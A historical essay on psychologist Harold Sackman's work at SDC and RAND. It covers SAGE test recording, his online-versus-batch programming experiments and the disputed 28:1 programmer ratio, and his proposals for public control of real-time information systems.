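# Harold Sackman: psychologist of people and computers at SDC and RAND

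## Sackman's career and his work on the SAGE air defence system

Harold Sackman was an American psychologist who studied how people work with computers. In the 1960s he worked at the System Development Corporation (SDC), a nonprofit company in Santa Monica, California, that wrote programs and trained crews for the US Air Force. By 1972 he had moved to the RAND Corporation, the research institute SDC had split off from. Programmers remember him for an experiment of the late 1960s in which some subjects took many times as long as others to do the same task. Forecasters remember him for a 1974 report attacking Delphi, a method of polling anonymous experts in several rounds. He also wrote at length on how the public might control large computer systems.

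### From a psychology laboratory to SDC

In August 1950 John Kennedy, a consultant to RAND, urged the institute to study how people behave when they work with machines. RAND set up a Systems Research Laboratory to do this in May 1951. Marzocco (1956), in *The Story of SDD*, counted fewer than six people on its staff that autumn, including Kennedy, two other psychologists and the mathematician Allen Newell. They built a mock-up of the air defence station at Tacoma, Washington, with radar scopes, and fed it simulated air traffic computed on IBM machines. Twenty-eight college students staffed it from February to June 1952. The researchers mainly wanted to learn how a complex organisation behaves, but the Air Force was more interested in how good the students had become.

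A military crew followed in early 1953 and worked eight hours a day for about five weeks. The staff kept making the problems harder, and the crew learned to cope with loads that Marzocco judged it could not have handled without the training. The two runs are good evidence that crews improved, but he mentions no untrained crew for comparison, so it is hard to tell from them which part of the training was responsible. The Air Force still gave RAND a $1.2 million contract in August 1953 to turn the laboratory method into a programme for the air division covering southern California. Crews there would work at their own radar sets against simulated traffic and learn immediately, as a team, how they had done.

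In the same years the Lincoln Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was developing SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which used computers to do much of the manual work of air defence. At each SAGE direction centre a large IBM computer, the AN/FSQ-7, took in radar data, tracked aircraft and sent guidance for weapons. Officers and airmen sat at consoles, watched the displays and entered commands with switches. SAGE was a real-time system, meaning that it had to respond to events fast enough to affect them while they were still happening.

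Marzocco reported that SAGE needed more people, not fewer. A direction centre required more than a hundred officers and airmen for air defence jobs alone, and they needed more skill and closer teamwork than before. The project needed psychologists to help train and test the crew and the program together, because a crew could make mistakes even when the computer worked properly, and even a good crew would fail if the program showed it an aircraft too late.

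In spring 1955 the Air Force asked RAND to take over the computer programs as well. Programmers had to fit each centre's program to the local geography, radars and airbases, then revise it constantly as errors turned up or new weapons arrived. RAND's management and trustees felt that the task would conflict with the institute's main purpose, but they accepted it because no other contractor was available. By autumn 1956 the division doing this work employed more than 800 people, and RAND then spun it off as SDC. According to Baum's *The System Builders*, a history the company published in 1981, SDC began in 1956 as a nonprofit corporation sponsored by the Air Force and became for-profit in 1969.

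### Operating time and the recording of whole test runs

By March 1962 Sackman was at SDC and writing with J. B. Munson about how long the SAGE computer took to complete its work. The direction centre program consisted of about 40 subprograms that ran one after another in a repeating cycle, and SDC called each full cycle a frame. A heavy load of radar returns and aircraft tracks could slow the cycle, leaving the crew to act on older information. The length of a frame under load therefore directly affected how large an air battle the system could manage.

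Sackman and Munson's *Investigation of Computer Operating Time and System Capacity for Man-Machine Digital Systems* (1964), published in the *Journal of the ACM*, brought the subject into the open literature. "Man-machine digital system" was Sackman's term for an organisation in which people and computers do a job together. The work apparently rested on live tests that SDC ran with military crews across several air divisions, with recordings from nine direction centres. Sackman and Munson had first written up those tests in a March 1962 report classified secret. An unclassified SDC report from 1963 gives no figure for the system's capacity, but it includes the finding that the part of the program that dealt with the operators' switches had proved especially critical.

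*Chronicles as a Regenerative Recording, System Testing, and Analysis Concept for SAGE* (Sackman, 1963) describes the tool that kept the tests useful long after they ended. Earlier SAGE recording programs kept only selected data, so investigators could not later recover anything else. Chronicles, which Munson designed in 1961, kept enough to run the whole exercise again, an approach Sackman called regenerative recording. It first copied the tables in the computer's permanent memory to fix the starting conditions, then recorded the inputs: switch actions, radar data, punched cards, messages from other centres, and the time. For a replay, the computer restored the tables and read the recorded inputs in their original order, and the program went through the same steps as before. Chronicles did not need to record outputs because the rerun produced them again.

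Recording the inputs took surprisingly little computer time. They came to at most about 10,000 computer words every five seconds or so, which filled one or two tapes an hour. Writing a word to tape took 325 microseconds, but the instruction occupied the central computer for only 6 microseconds, leaving it free for air defence the rest of the time. Sackman therefore put the added operating time at about 2% (6 divided by 325). Chronicles added at most 0.35 seconds to a frame, while the standard operational recording program could add up to three seconds. Some of the time inputs were hard to access and went unrecorded, so a replay differed slightly in its timing from the original.

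Sackman's main interest was in what this did for experiments. Suppose SDC wants to know whether a new version of the SAGE program, Model 9, runs faster than the old Model 8. The usual way is to go back to the same centre with the same crew and the same test problem, and even then the crew will not behave as it did the first time. With Chronicles one can play the old battle, including more than 6,000 switch actions by the operators, into the new program. Sackman put the gain in terms of the standard error of the difference between the two average frame times, which in the usual notation is

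√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2r₁₂σ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors of the two averages, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two runs. If the runs match perfectly, σ₁ equals σ₂ and r₁₂ equals 1, so the expression is zero and any remaining difference is due to the program.

That zero applies only to two runs of one battle and does not show how closely that battle resembles the next one. The operators on the tape also cannot react to anything. If Model 9 had put a different picture on their screens, real operators would have pressed different switches. The method is therefore much better suited to questions about the machine's speed than to questions about how a crew works with a new program.

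In practice, the comparison fell well short of the formula. When the Model 8 tape ran in Model 9, alarms over switch actions increased and interceptor tracking got worse. The Model 9 master tape also had many errors. Programmers had to rework several parts before the rerun was acceptable. Sackman still considered the frame-time comparison valid, and the extra programming cost far less than another field test.

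The same tapes were used in four other studies, and those that did not change the program caused less trouble. One compared the existing method of handling switch actions with two experimental methods, and was running into programming problems. Another used about 50,000 console actions to measure how often each kind of operator used each kind of switch in a credible wartime setting. SDC had not planned the field tests around that question, and without the recordings the data would have been lost. The third examined message traffic between centres, and the last counted how often individual computer instructions occurred. Sackman recommended ordinary recording for investigators who knew in advance exactly what they wanted, since it saved the expense of a rerun.

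He also had larger uses in mind, but he called them suggestive and had not systematically studied their cost. If Chronicles ran all the time, commanders could reconstruct a false alarm afterwards to answer the question "What really happened?" Operators could watch their own actions at their consoles after an exercise. Another program might score a crew, find its weak points and alter the recorded battle to target them, but the scoring programs did not yet exist. Sackman wanted designers of every real-time system to build in such a memory from the start.

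### Batch processing and time-sharing

SAGE operators had a computer that responded at once, but most people who used computers in the early 1960s worked offline, by batch processing. A programmer punched a program onto cards and handed the deck in at the computer centre. The staff ran it along with everybody else's jobs and returned a printout, often hours later. If a mistyped character had made the program fail, the programmer corrected the card and joined the queue again. The wait between handing in a job and getting the result is called the turnaround time. Hawthorne (1966), in *A Simulation Study of a Proposed Computer Installation*, used it to measure how different equipment, job loads and operating policies affected a data processing centre.

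Batch processing kept an expensive machine busy but made people wait. Giving one person sole use of a large computer for as long as the work took would have cost too much, according to an article in Datamation (1964) on SDC's own system. Time-sharing, or online working, avoided that cost by letting many people use one computer at once. Users sit at terminals, each perhaps with a different program, and the computer serves them in turn so quickly that each seems to have it to himself. A programmer can try something, see it fail and try again within minutes.

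SDC came to time-sharing through a cancelled contract. It had prepared a building for a new computer that was to run a successor to the SAGE centres, but the Air Force dropped the project in 1960. The Defense Department bought one of the machines, the Q-32, for its Advanced Research Projects Agency and placed it at SDC for research on military command. It arrived in July 1961 and was working by March 1962. The agency's new monitor for the contract, J. C. R. Licklider, was a strong advocate of time-sharing, and SDC built a time-sharing system on the Q-32. Baum, a company historian with reason to favour SDC, calls it the first large general-purpose one, and SDC was certainly early. SDC also had staff psychologists who were used to running experiments on people at consoles. The company could test on its own premises whether time-sharing made programmers better at their work or only happier,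 and Sackman took up the question.

### Posts and books

Little about Sackman's life before SDC is on record. His entry in VIAF, which combines libraries' records of author names, gives no year of birth or death. An SDC colleague called him "Dr." in 1968, which suggests he had a doctorate, but his university and the dates of his degrees are unknown. The dates he joined and left SDC are also unknown. Baum's roughly 300-page history of the company mentions him once, in connection with a book.

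Wiley published Sackman's 638-page book *Computers, System Science, and Evolving Society: The Challenge of Man-Machine Digital Systems* in New York in 1967. VIAF also lists a Japanese title, presumably for a translation, that transliterates the last words of the subtitle. Sackman's busiest year in print was 1968. The *Harold Sackman* page on dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, lists five papers from that year. Three are on how well people work with computers, one is on a public philosophy for real-time systems, and one, *System development corporation*, is named after his employer.

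Four books came out in the next few years:

- *Man-computer problem solving* (1970) set out his experiments on time-sharing and batch processing.
- *The Information Utility and Social Choice* (1970), which he edited with Norman Nie, collected papers for a conference that the University of Chicago, Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Federation of Information Processing Societies had sponsored. An information utility was a proposed public computer service that would reach homes and offices much as electricity does.
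- *Mass information and social excellence* (1971), as the New York Public Library catalogues it, was a book of his own on computers and society.
- *On line planning* (1972), which he edited with Ronald Citrenbaum, dealt with planning at the terminal.

The earliest dated evidence of Sackman at RAND is a September 1972 paper, *Planning information utilities for community excellence*. In 1973 RAND reissued his introduction to the 1972 volume *Computers and the Problems of Society* as *Computers and Human Problems*. He was still studying people at work. For a RAND report, he and Blackwell had each subject describe one problem from their job that they had solved with a computer and one that they had solved without. The Delphi report followed in 1974. In April of that year the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), an association of computing societies, held a conference in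 Vienna on human choice and computers. VIAF lists the proceedings under Sackman's name.

He appears to have published less after that, though the bibliographies may be incomplete. The proceedings of a later conference in the same series, held in Stockholm in 1985, also appear under his name. At IFIP's 1992 congress, he took part in a panel on the aims and scope of the federation's draft code of ethics. His last publication listed in dblp is *The American Computer Plague*, a four-page conference paper from 1997 on muscular, visual, radiation and stress disorders among people at computer workstations.

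## His experiments on programmers and computer users

In the mid-1960s managers of computer centres had to decide whether time-sharing was worth its price, since it needed more equipment and more elaborate programs than batch processing on the same computer. Its supporters expected it to save enough of programmers' time to cover the extra cost, while its critics thought that easy access to the machine would make programmers lazy and careless. Almost nobody had tested either claim. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1966) reported two experiments that SDC had carried out for the Advanced Research Projects Agency, one by Grant and Sackman on experienced programmers and one by Erikson on trainees.

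### Twelve programmers and two programs

Grant and Sackman's 12 subjects had an average of seven years' experience. Each wrote two programs. The algebra program had to read equations typed at a terminal, calculate their values and catch certain typing errors. The maze program had to find the only path through a maze of 20 by 20 cells. Everyone wrote the code away from the computer, because the experiment was about debugging, or finding and removing errors. Timing started once the program had compiled (been translated into machine instructions) without serious format errors, and stopped when it handled a standard set of test inputs correctly.

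Programmers working online debugged at a terminal of SDC's time-sharing system. Those working offline handed in written instructions, a member of staff ran the program on the same system, and they got the result after two hours. The two-hour wait was a compromise, considerably shorter than at most batch centres, but most of the subjects still complained about it.

A programmer who has debugged a program once cannot usefully debug it again, so Grant and Sackman could not simply have everyone do the same program both ways. They used a 2-by-2 Latin square, in which each group of six worked on one program online and the other offline. The average debugging times were:

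| Program | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 34.5 hours (group I) | 50.2 hours (group II) |
| Maze | 4.0 hours (group II) | 12.3 hours (group I) |

The column averages are about 19 hours online and 31 offline. Both groups and both programs contribute equally to each column, so if group II were five hours slower than group I on both programs, the extra hours would raise both averages equally and cancel out in the comparison. They would not cancel if group II took twice as long at everything, because doubling adds many more hours to the algebra program than to the maze.

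The spread between people was about as large as the averages, and the standard deviation for offline algebra was 58.9 hours. An analysis of variance on the raw hours found no significant difference between online and offline. Sackman and colleagues then took the square root of each time, which reduces the influence of very long ones, and the difference reached the .10 level, meaning that a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten if the mode made no difference. When they also adjusted for each person's coding skill, the difference reached the .025 level. The online average was lower for both programs, which gives some support to an online advantage, but a result that becomes significant only on the third analysis of 12 people is weak evidence.

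The hours also included time spent waiting for results. Four two-hour waits would account for 8 of the 8.3 hours between the two averages for the maze. The experiment therefore shows that people finish sooner when the computer responds at once, but not that they debug better. Sackman and colleagues recognized this, and thought the gap might disappear as turnaround time approached zero.

Erikson's experiment counted against that idea. Nine trainees wrote a program to sort numbers and another to solve a puzzle with four marked cubes. In the noninteractive condition, they had to quit the system after every attempt to run the program, but they usually waited only minutes to get back on. They still took 4.7 hours on the sorting program, against 0.71 in the interactive condition, and 13.6 hours on the puzzle, against 9.2. The difference in hours was significant only at the .13 level, or .06 after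 Erikson divided each person's time by the length of the program. All the trainees also used TINT, a language made for interactive work, so those in the noninteractive condition couldn't use much of what it was designed to offer.

Erikson's trainees used far less computer time online, while the experienced programmers in the other experiment used somewhat more, though not significantly so. Sackman and colleagues suggested that trainees who could work without interruption may not have had to keep recalling the problem, or that the experienced programmers may have run the machine more often to save their own effort. They said they could not tell from their results which explanation was right.

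### The 28:1 ratio

The differences between programmers struck Sackman and colleagues most. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28:1. The ratio was 26:1 for debugging the maze program and 16:1 for writing the algebra code. The researchers thought employers could make vast savings by weeding out poor performers.

However, they had no way to do this detecting. Scores on a written test of programming knowledge had no detectable correlation with the experienced programmers' performance. Among the trainees, the scores correlated with class grades, but neither predicted performance in the experiment. A factor analysis, which looks for measures that rise and fall together, also distinguished two separate skills, programming quickly and writing short programs that ran fast.

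Dickey re-examined the individual results in *Programmer Variability* (1981) and found that the 170 hours and the 6 hours came from people working under very different conditions. The slowest programmer had worked offline in machine language, writing the computer's own instructions. The fastest had worked online in JTS, a higher-level language. Three of the 12 had chosen machine language, and one of the other nine had learned JTS just for the experiment. Group II also had 4.6 times as much experience of time-sharing as group I.

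Sackman himself published better figures in a review later in 1968, giving the ranges for debugging separately for each condition: 14:1 and 13:1 online, and 6:1 and 9:1 offline. These differences are still large, but at most about half the famous 28:1. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, also found a maximum of 14:1 within a condition, and 9.5:1 without the machine-language programmers. Dickey attributed only 5:1 to the programmers themselves after allowing for mode, language and experience.

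The man who took 170 hours affects the main comparison too. Without him, the other five offline programmers averaged about 26 hours on the algebra program, less than the online average of 34.5. A fair comparison would also leave out the slowest online programmer, who must have taken around 80 hours, judging by the range. That lowers the online average to about 25, so nearly all of the online group's advantage on this program depends on two people.

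Sackman, Erikson and Grant published the two experiments in *Communications of the ACM* in January 1968. This widely read version gave the 28:1 ratio but not the individual results, which were in the original SDC report and the less accessible journal article. According to Dickey, a panellist quoted the range at a NATO conference on software engineering that October, the trade press repeated it, and it went from there into books by Edward Yourdon and others. Gerald Weinberg was more careful in 1971, pointing out that the experimenters had checked only whether programs passed the tests, not how good they were. Jones remarks in *Three books discuss three small data sets* (2019) that the role of the subjects' different techniques was forgotten as the ratio spread.

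Sackman was partly responsible for this, since *Man-computer problem solving*, his 1970 book on the experiments, reprinted the table with the 28:1 ratio. According to Jones, the book also had survey data and a discussion of the experiment's uncertainties that the papers lacked. Dickey cites it as one of the places where the individual results appeared, so a reader who checked it could have worked out what was wrong with the ratio.

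### How much programmers differ

The ratio of the slowest time to the fastest tends to grow as more people take part, because a larger group is more likely to include someone extremely slow. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) gives an example in which programmers took between 3.8 and 63 hours to write the same program in Java, a ratio of 17:1. The programmer a quarter of the way from the slow end took 18.5 hours and the one a quarter of the way from the fast end took 7.25, a ratio of about 2.6:1.

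Prechelt made the same kind of comparison across 61 tasks from controlled experiments, with 614 people in all. The typical member of the slower half took about twice as long as the typical member of the faster half. Differences of more than 10:1 between individuals were rare except in programming tasks. Many of the subjects were students with similar training, which may have made them more alike than programmers at work. Some finished early by handing in worse programs.

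In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen accepted only solutions of adequate quality. Across 21 programming tasks, the more productive half of developers produced on average 2.44 times as much per hour as the other half. About 30% of the variation came from the same developer doing better on some tasks than on others. Bill Nichols of the Software Engineering Institute also found that a developer who is productive on one task is not necessarily productive on another, according to *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020). Judging anyone by a single program, as was done to get the 28:1 ratio, is therefore risky.

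Some writers think the large differences are real. In *What Does 10x Mean?*, McConnell calls a tenfold difference between equally experienced programmers one of the most replicated results in the field. Jørgensen also describes a company where the most productive quarter of nearly 200 programmers completed 77% of the tasks over 12 years, although not all of them worked full time on the system. The best and worst programmers can be ten times apart, but someone hiring from the middle of the field should expect a difference closer to two or three times. Outside computing, *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), a work of economics, cites the 1968 paper's order-of-magnitude difference as a comparison for the spread among scientists.

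### Lampson's critique

The first journal article on the experienced programmers, by Grant and Sackman, came out in 1967 with a reply printed straight after it. In that reply, *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* (1967), Butler Lampson, then at Berkeley, welcomed the attempt to measure programmers but thought the numbers meant little. He noted that one group had taken 60% longer than another to code the algebra program, yet the analysis could not rule out chance. He wanted better experiments rather than more elaborate statistics on poor ones.

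Lampson's main objection was to what Grant and Sackman had called "online". To change a line of a JTS program, a programmer at SDC had to edit the text, compile the whole program again and load the result. Compiling something like the algebra program took 10 or 15 minutes at the terminal. He could avoid this by changing the program in machine language, but then had to refer to places in it by numerical address. On the newer systems Lampson had in mind, the programmer corrected a line in the language he had written it in, and the change took about 10 seconds. SDC's system often felt like batch processing with a short wait. Lampson concluded that its advantage of roughly two to one gave only a hint of what a good interactive system could do.

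Sackman thought the computer-time results depended just as much on the machine. SDC's computer stopped calculating while it moved one user's program out of main memory and another's in, so small requests used more of its time than they would have used on a newer system. Even so, he calculated that the programmers' time had cost more than twice as much as the machine's, assuming $10 an hour for a programmer and $350 an hour for a comparable computer.

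Sackman and colleagues admitted many of the same weaknesses in December 1966 and called the studies tentative. They had few subjects and only one computer facility, and nobody knew how representative the problems were. But they worried mainly about a bias in favour of time-sharing, since the online condition was real and the offline one simulated. Lampson's argument suggests a bias in the other direction, because the online system was poor. Neither side could say which bias was larger, so the experiment is useful evidence about SDC's system in 1966 but weak evidence about time-sharing in general.

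Sackman's group and Lampson also disagreed about what makes a good programmer. Sackman and colleagues suggested that beginners differ in one general skill, which splits into specialised skills with experience. Lampson replied that good programmers move between kinds of problem fairly easily, and he suspected that innate ability mattered most once people were familiar with computers. He thought the data did not support the idea of specialised skills. He was also unimpressed by the proposal to find and reassign poor performers because, he said, every supervisor already knew it would save money, but there were too few good programmers to replace them.

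### The review of five experiments

By spring 1968 Sackman could compare his results with other people's. Gold, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had asked 60 students to make decisions for a building firm in a simulated market. Schatzoff, Tsao and Wiig, also at MIT, had given programming problems to four students. Smith, at Stanford, had tested 127 students to compare ordinary batch processing with an "instant" version that returned results within minutes. Together with the two SDC experiments, these studies had 212 subjects, most of them students or trainees.

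| Experiment | Subjects | Less human time | Less computer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erikson | 9 | Time-sharing, 1.9:1 | Time-sharing, 3.4:1 |
| Grant and Sackman | 12 | Time-sharing, 1.6:1 | Batch, 1.4:1 |
| Gold | 60 | Time-sharing, 1.2:1 | Batch, 5.7:1 |
| Schatzoff, Tsao and Wiig | 4 | Batch, 2.1:1 | Time-sharing, 1.1:1 |
| Smith | 127 | Instant batch, 1.2:1 | Ordinary batch, 1.5:1 |

Sackman counted Smith's instant batch as a form of time-sharing, and by that count four of the five experiments found that time-sharing saved human time. The exception was the experiment by Schatzoff, Tsao and Wiig, because its four students were used to batch processing and kept working that way at the terminal, though even they finished in fewer days. Computer time showed no clear trend, and total costs were about equal in three of the five.

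Smith's subjects got quick answers but could not interact with a running program, so his result supports fast turnaround and is not evidence for or against interactive use. Nobody had yet compared time-sharing with an equally fast batch system, the comparison managers most needed. Only Gold had measured how well people did the task as well as how long they took. His time-sharing group made an average simulated profit of $1,404, compared with $1,215 for the batch group, and independent raters judged that the time-sharing group understood the problem better.

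Sackman again concluded that differences between people outweighed differences between systems. This held in all three experiments that had analysed individual differences, but those were the smallest, with 25 subjects in total. He also compared the gap between the best and worst person with the gap between two averages, which is usually smaller. The finding is probably right for these small groups, but the ratios exaggerate it.

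Sackman wanted experimenters to find out what people did between runs, including the time they spent thinking away from the machine. He proposed regenerative recording, the method he had used for SAGE, so that researchers could replay a whole terminal session.

### Larger trials and real problems

Sackman had a much bigger sample at the Air Force Academy. *Real-World Experimentation Comparing Time-Sharing and Batch Processing in Teaching Computer Science* (Sackman, 1973) describes the Academy's comparison of the two modes in an introductory course for 415 cadets. The cadets all used the same computer and language, which removed two of the weaknesses in the earlier work, and they had 12 standard problems to solve. An earlier trial with 60 cadets had tested the procedure.

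Cadets took the same elapsed time to finish their problems with time-sharing as with batch, and batch needed fewer computer runs. Batch was easier for beginners with well-defined problems, while time-sharing suited more skilled users with open-ended ones. The cadets still preferred time-sharing. *Interactive Programming* (Reaser and Carrow, 1975) reprinted a later table of Sackman's that puts the main study's working hours slightly in favour of batch, at 1.1:1, and shows batch using about half as much computer time. This is the best evidence Sackman had on beginners, and it goes against the view that quicker access makes everyone faster, but it cannot settle the question for professionals.

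Reaser and Carrow, who were evaluating time-sharing for the US Army, objected that all the experiments in the table used small academic exercises. In 1974 they followed 51 ordinary programming jobs at the Army's Computer Systems Command, 24 in batch and 27 on a new interactive system. Programmers spent 0.94 hours per line of code in batch and 0.46 on the interactive system, which also cost less per line despite the extra equipment. But the jobs were whatever came up, so the two sets may not have been equally hard. The "interactive" programmers also often edited at the terminal and then ran the job in the background while they did something else, so the result favours having a terminal but not necessarily staying at it while the program runs.

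At RAND, Sackman took up the broader question of where in the course of solving a problem a computer helps. *Preliminary Investigation of Real-World Problem Solving with and without Computers* (Sackman, 1973) reports a pilot study in which eight RAND professionals and 11 graduate students filled in a long questionnaire about important problems from their own work. They supplied 37 problems, some solved with a computer and some without. Sackman divided problem solving into nine stages and asked how well these stages fitted the problems.

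The stages of problem solving looked much the same with or without a computer. The computer helped people most when they were testing a solution, and hardly at all when they were finding a problem or planning how to tackle it. Sackman also found that people sometimes cut the problem to fit the software they had, which he called "procrustean" after the robber in Greek legend who made travellers fit his bed.

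Sackman and Blackwell (1974), in *Studies in Real-World Problem Solving with and without Computers*, repeated the comparison with 43 people and about 400 questionnaire items. The stages were again similar, and many people were dissatisfied with software that forced them to adapt to it. Computers also led people to specialise more in particular parts of the work. Sackman and Blackwell recommended designing better systems and developing "ideal" teams for solving problems with computers.

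These studies were more realistic because they were less controlled. People described problems they had chosen themselves and already solved, and the problems people take to a computer probably differ from those they don't. Their answers are good evidence of what frustrated users, but much weaker evidence that the computer changed how anyone solved a problem, or that it left the basic stages unchanged.

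## His proposals for public control of computer systems

Sackman's experiments examined how well people work with computers, but he also feared that a small technical elite would control them. His 1967 book, *Computers, System Science, and Evolving Society*, found some readers outside computing. The *Canadian Psychiatric Association Journal* reviewed it (*Book Review*, 1969), and a paper on education at a 1968 computer conference cited it. At the same conference, Sackman referred his audience to the book for a longer discussion of the problems in developing a public philosophy for computer systems.

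*A public philosophy for real time information systems*, Sackman's eight-page paper in the proceedings of the December 1968 Fall Joint Computer Conference, made a political argument. He complained that computer scientists had treated human values as outside their work, while most of the public had never dealt with a computer directly. He expected this to change soon. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone and broadcasting companies, had opened an inquiry into computers and communications, and public computer services seemed close. He argued that refusing to take a position on these services was still taking a position.

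### Information power

Sackman defined a real-time information system by three requirements:

1. It continually senses selected changes in its environment and responds to them.
2. It does so in time to control some of the events while they are happening.
3. It keeps its performance within acceptable limits, as judged by continual testing of the results.

The definition doesn't mention computers, and a hospital ward where nurses watch the patients would probably meet it. Sackman saw that it might seem to cover everything, so he explained what it left out. Batch processing, planning and the analysis of past events are not real-time because nobody uses them to control events as they occur. A system can also stop being real-time by failing. His examples were SAGE letting a bomber reach its target and mistaken entries swamping SABRE, an airline reservation system.

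Sackman's argument about power starts from the link between information and action. A book stores knowledge, but a reader still has to decide to act on it. Radio and television deliver information sooner, but they aren't directly connected to action either. In a real-time system such as SAGE, collecting information leads directly to control. Sackman called this "information power". He expected it to spread because he thought real-time control would follow wherever computers could get at information.

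Sackman argued that in a democracy the public is the ultimate source of power, so whoever holds information power holds it in trust for the public. SAGE, the system he knew best, fit this ideal poorly. The Air Force ran it, and the report that he and Munson wrote on its field tests was secret.

Sackman expected a "technological meritocracy" to take charge if the public did not. He proposed to prevent this with checks and balances between competing groups and competing systems, all operating in the open. The new technology could help, since people could use it to vote more often, give their opinions on important issues by electronic polling, and watch elected officials more closely. He wanted designers to build public participation into a system from the start, and the public to have real choices instead of rigged ones.

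He also saw a danger in his own remedy. A "fickle and changeable public" might gain too much control over officials who had to answer to constant polls, and the majority could then tyrannize minorities more effectively than before. He took this fear from Alexis de Tocqueville's book on American democracy. Sackman answered that the public and its representatives would have to work harder and accept more responsibility, and that a long series of experiments would show the right balance. He proposed no specific limit on what a majority could do with its electronic votes.

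Sackman also left several practical questions open. He asked whether people should pay for information by the meter, as they do for gas, or get it free, as they do from radio. He also asked whether government or private companies should provide it, who would evaluate the evaluators, and where public information ends and private information begins. The last question is a serious problem for his scheme. A real-time system needs constant surveillance of whatever it controls, so a system that controls social affairs has to monitor people. Checks and balances can limit how anyone uses the results, but they do not by themselves limit how much the system collects.

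Sackman acknowledged that social control by computer had become a terrifying idea. He mentioned Big Brother, the dictator in George Orwell's *1984*, and the Golem, the artificial servant of Jewish legend that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had used in a book about machines. In Sackman's paper, computers do what some group of people has set them up to do, and he warned about which group that would be. He did not discuss machines with aims of their own.

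### The argument from pragmatism

Sackman thought American pragmatism, which judges ideas by their practical consequences, already offered the philosophy he needed. From Charles Peirce he took the view that a statement's meaning lies in its conceivable practical effects, and that people find out whether it is true by repeated experiment. William James had extended this to all human experience. James also believed in a loosely connected "pluriverse" instead of a universe with one fixed design, and Sackman thought this left room for many different sciences of real-time systems.

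John Dewey mattered most to Sackman because Dewey wanted to use experiment to reform society. According to Sackman, Dewey cared less about whether social behaviour was "true" or "false" than about how effective it was and how to improve it. Dewey also insisted that an informed public control the process. He believed that people would govern themselves more intelligently if they had free access to what society knew. Sackman asked whether the information utility, the proposed public computer service, might finally make this possible.

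Sackman wanted researchers to build trial versions of the utility, compare different ways for the public to use it, and publish the results for open debate. The public, or agencies it appointed and monitored, would then decide what to put into the next version. Each citizen would be both an experimenter and a subject, and would need lifelong education to do this well. Sackman admitted that this required more participation than any democracy had ever had, including the city-states of ancient Greece.

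Sackman argued that people can test a value by stating it as a hypothesis and defining it in terms of something measurable. Many philosophers and psychologists of the time would have objected that experiments belong in natural science and cannot test values. Sackman attributed this position to the logical positivists, who held that statements of value have no scientific meaning, and to most behaviourists. He said that earlier pragmatists could defend the testing of values only in principle, because they had no large social experiments to point to. He thought computers had changed that, and that SAGE and the manned space programme had shown that a large organisation could experiment on itself while it worked.

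He also argued that the objection would confine the experimental method to a "scientific priesthood" and deny it to the public. This doesn't show that the objection is wrong, though it might be a good reason to dislike it.

Suppose a town lets its residents vote electronically on the budget for a year. The trial can show whether more people vote and whether poor districts lose money, but someone has to decide how large a rise in voting would make up for a cut to a poor district before calling the trial a success. Sackman's definition of a real-time system leaves the same kind of decision open. Testing shows how well a system performs, but people still have to decide what level of performance is acceptable and to whom it must be acceptable.

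His two examples make this easy to overlook because their goals were already fixed. The Air Force wanted to stop bombers, and the space agency wanted to put astronauts into orbit and on the moon. Citizens often disagree about goals, whereas the engineers agreed on theirs and could experiment freely with ways to reach them.

A pragmatist can answer part of this criticism. People often learn what they value by living with the results, so residents who wanted quicker decisions might want them less after a year of them. But they would judge that year by other values, such as fairness, which the trial had not tested. Experiments can therefore help a society revise its goals one at a time, but they can't supply all of them. Under Sackman's requirement of public approval, the public chooses the goal by vote rather than by experiment, so the voting rules matter a great deal, as his own worry about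 fickle majorities suggests.

### Churchman's doubts

C. West Churchman, a philosopher and systems theorist at the University of California, Berkeley, spoke on the same subject at the same conference and was much less hopeful. In *Real Time Systems and Public Information* (1968), he asked whether anyone could build systems that would better inform the public about policy or the government about public opinion, and whether either kind would be desirable. He pointed out that newspapers and broadcasting already did a reasonable job of informing people but that not many people made use of them, and easier access might not change that.

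Churchman compared two views of information. In the first, citizens have goals in life and need accurate information to pursue them, so a good system removes ignorance. Anyone who believes this will want to build better systems and set up a large educational programme to teach people to use them. Sackman's hopes for the information utility were close to this view.

On the other view, no information about social policy is neutral, because people inform others in order to get them to act in a certain way. In Churchman's example from the Vietnam War, one man tells Americans that the North Vietnamese massacred 60,000 Catholics, while another tells them that American bombing killed as many North Vietnamese civilians. Both are trying to change what the listener thinks of the war. If so, more powerful information systems would give some groups a better tool for manipulating the public. Churchman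 predicted that a single such system would lead to civil war or fascism, and concluded that there should at least be several competing ones.

Churchman argued that a person can mislead even with true, well-documented statements by choosing which ones to report and how to interpret them. If someone says during an arms race that the Soviet Union will produce more engineers than the United States, the listener also hears a warning. Churchman therefore doubted that designers could simply attach a reliability rating to each piece of information.

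He said neither side knew how society worked, but he preferred the sceptical view because he thought talk of objective facts let designers avoid moral responsibility. He did not think information could mean whatever anyone wanted. He believed only some goals were morally legitimate, and that designers should state their moral commitments before they built anything. He complained that proposals for new systems never included a study of morality.

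Sackman and Churchman agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both wanted competing systems, and Churchman also described morality as a matter of experience or even experiment, with everyone as both subject and observer. They differed mainly over what had to come first. Sackman was willing to build trial systems and let the public correct their values along the way, while Churchman thought the first design would already contain somebody's values. Churchman had the stronger argument here, because designers have to decide what to measure before they have results. But he also said that nobody could claim expertise in morality, and he gave no method for telling a good commitment from a bad one. His free market in information also has a weakness, because rich groups can afford more information than poor ones.

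### The information utility and the market

Sackman did not invent the information utility. According to Logic's *the people's utility*, Martin Greenberger of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a national one in 1964, after seeing time-sharing at work there. Greenberger mainly wanted it to serve business and finance, but he thought it would need regulation to keep prices fair and give everyone access. By the end of the 1960s, companies were selling computer time over telephone lines, and some people expected households to subscribe soon.

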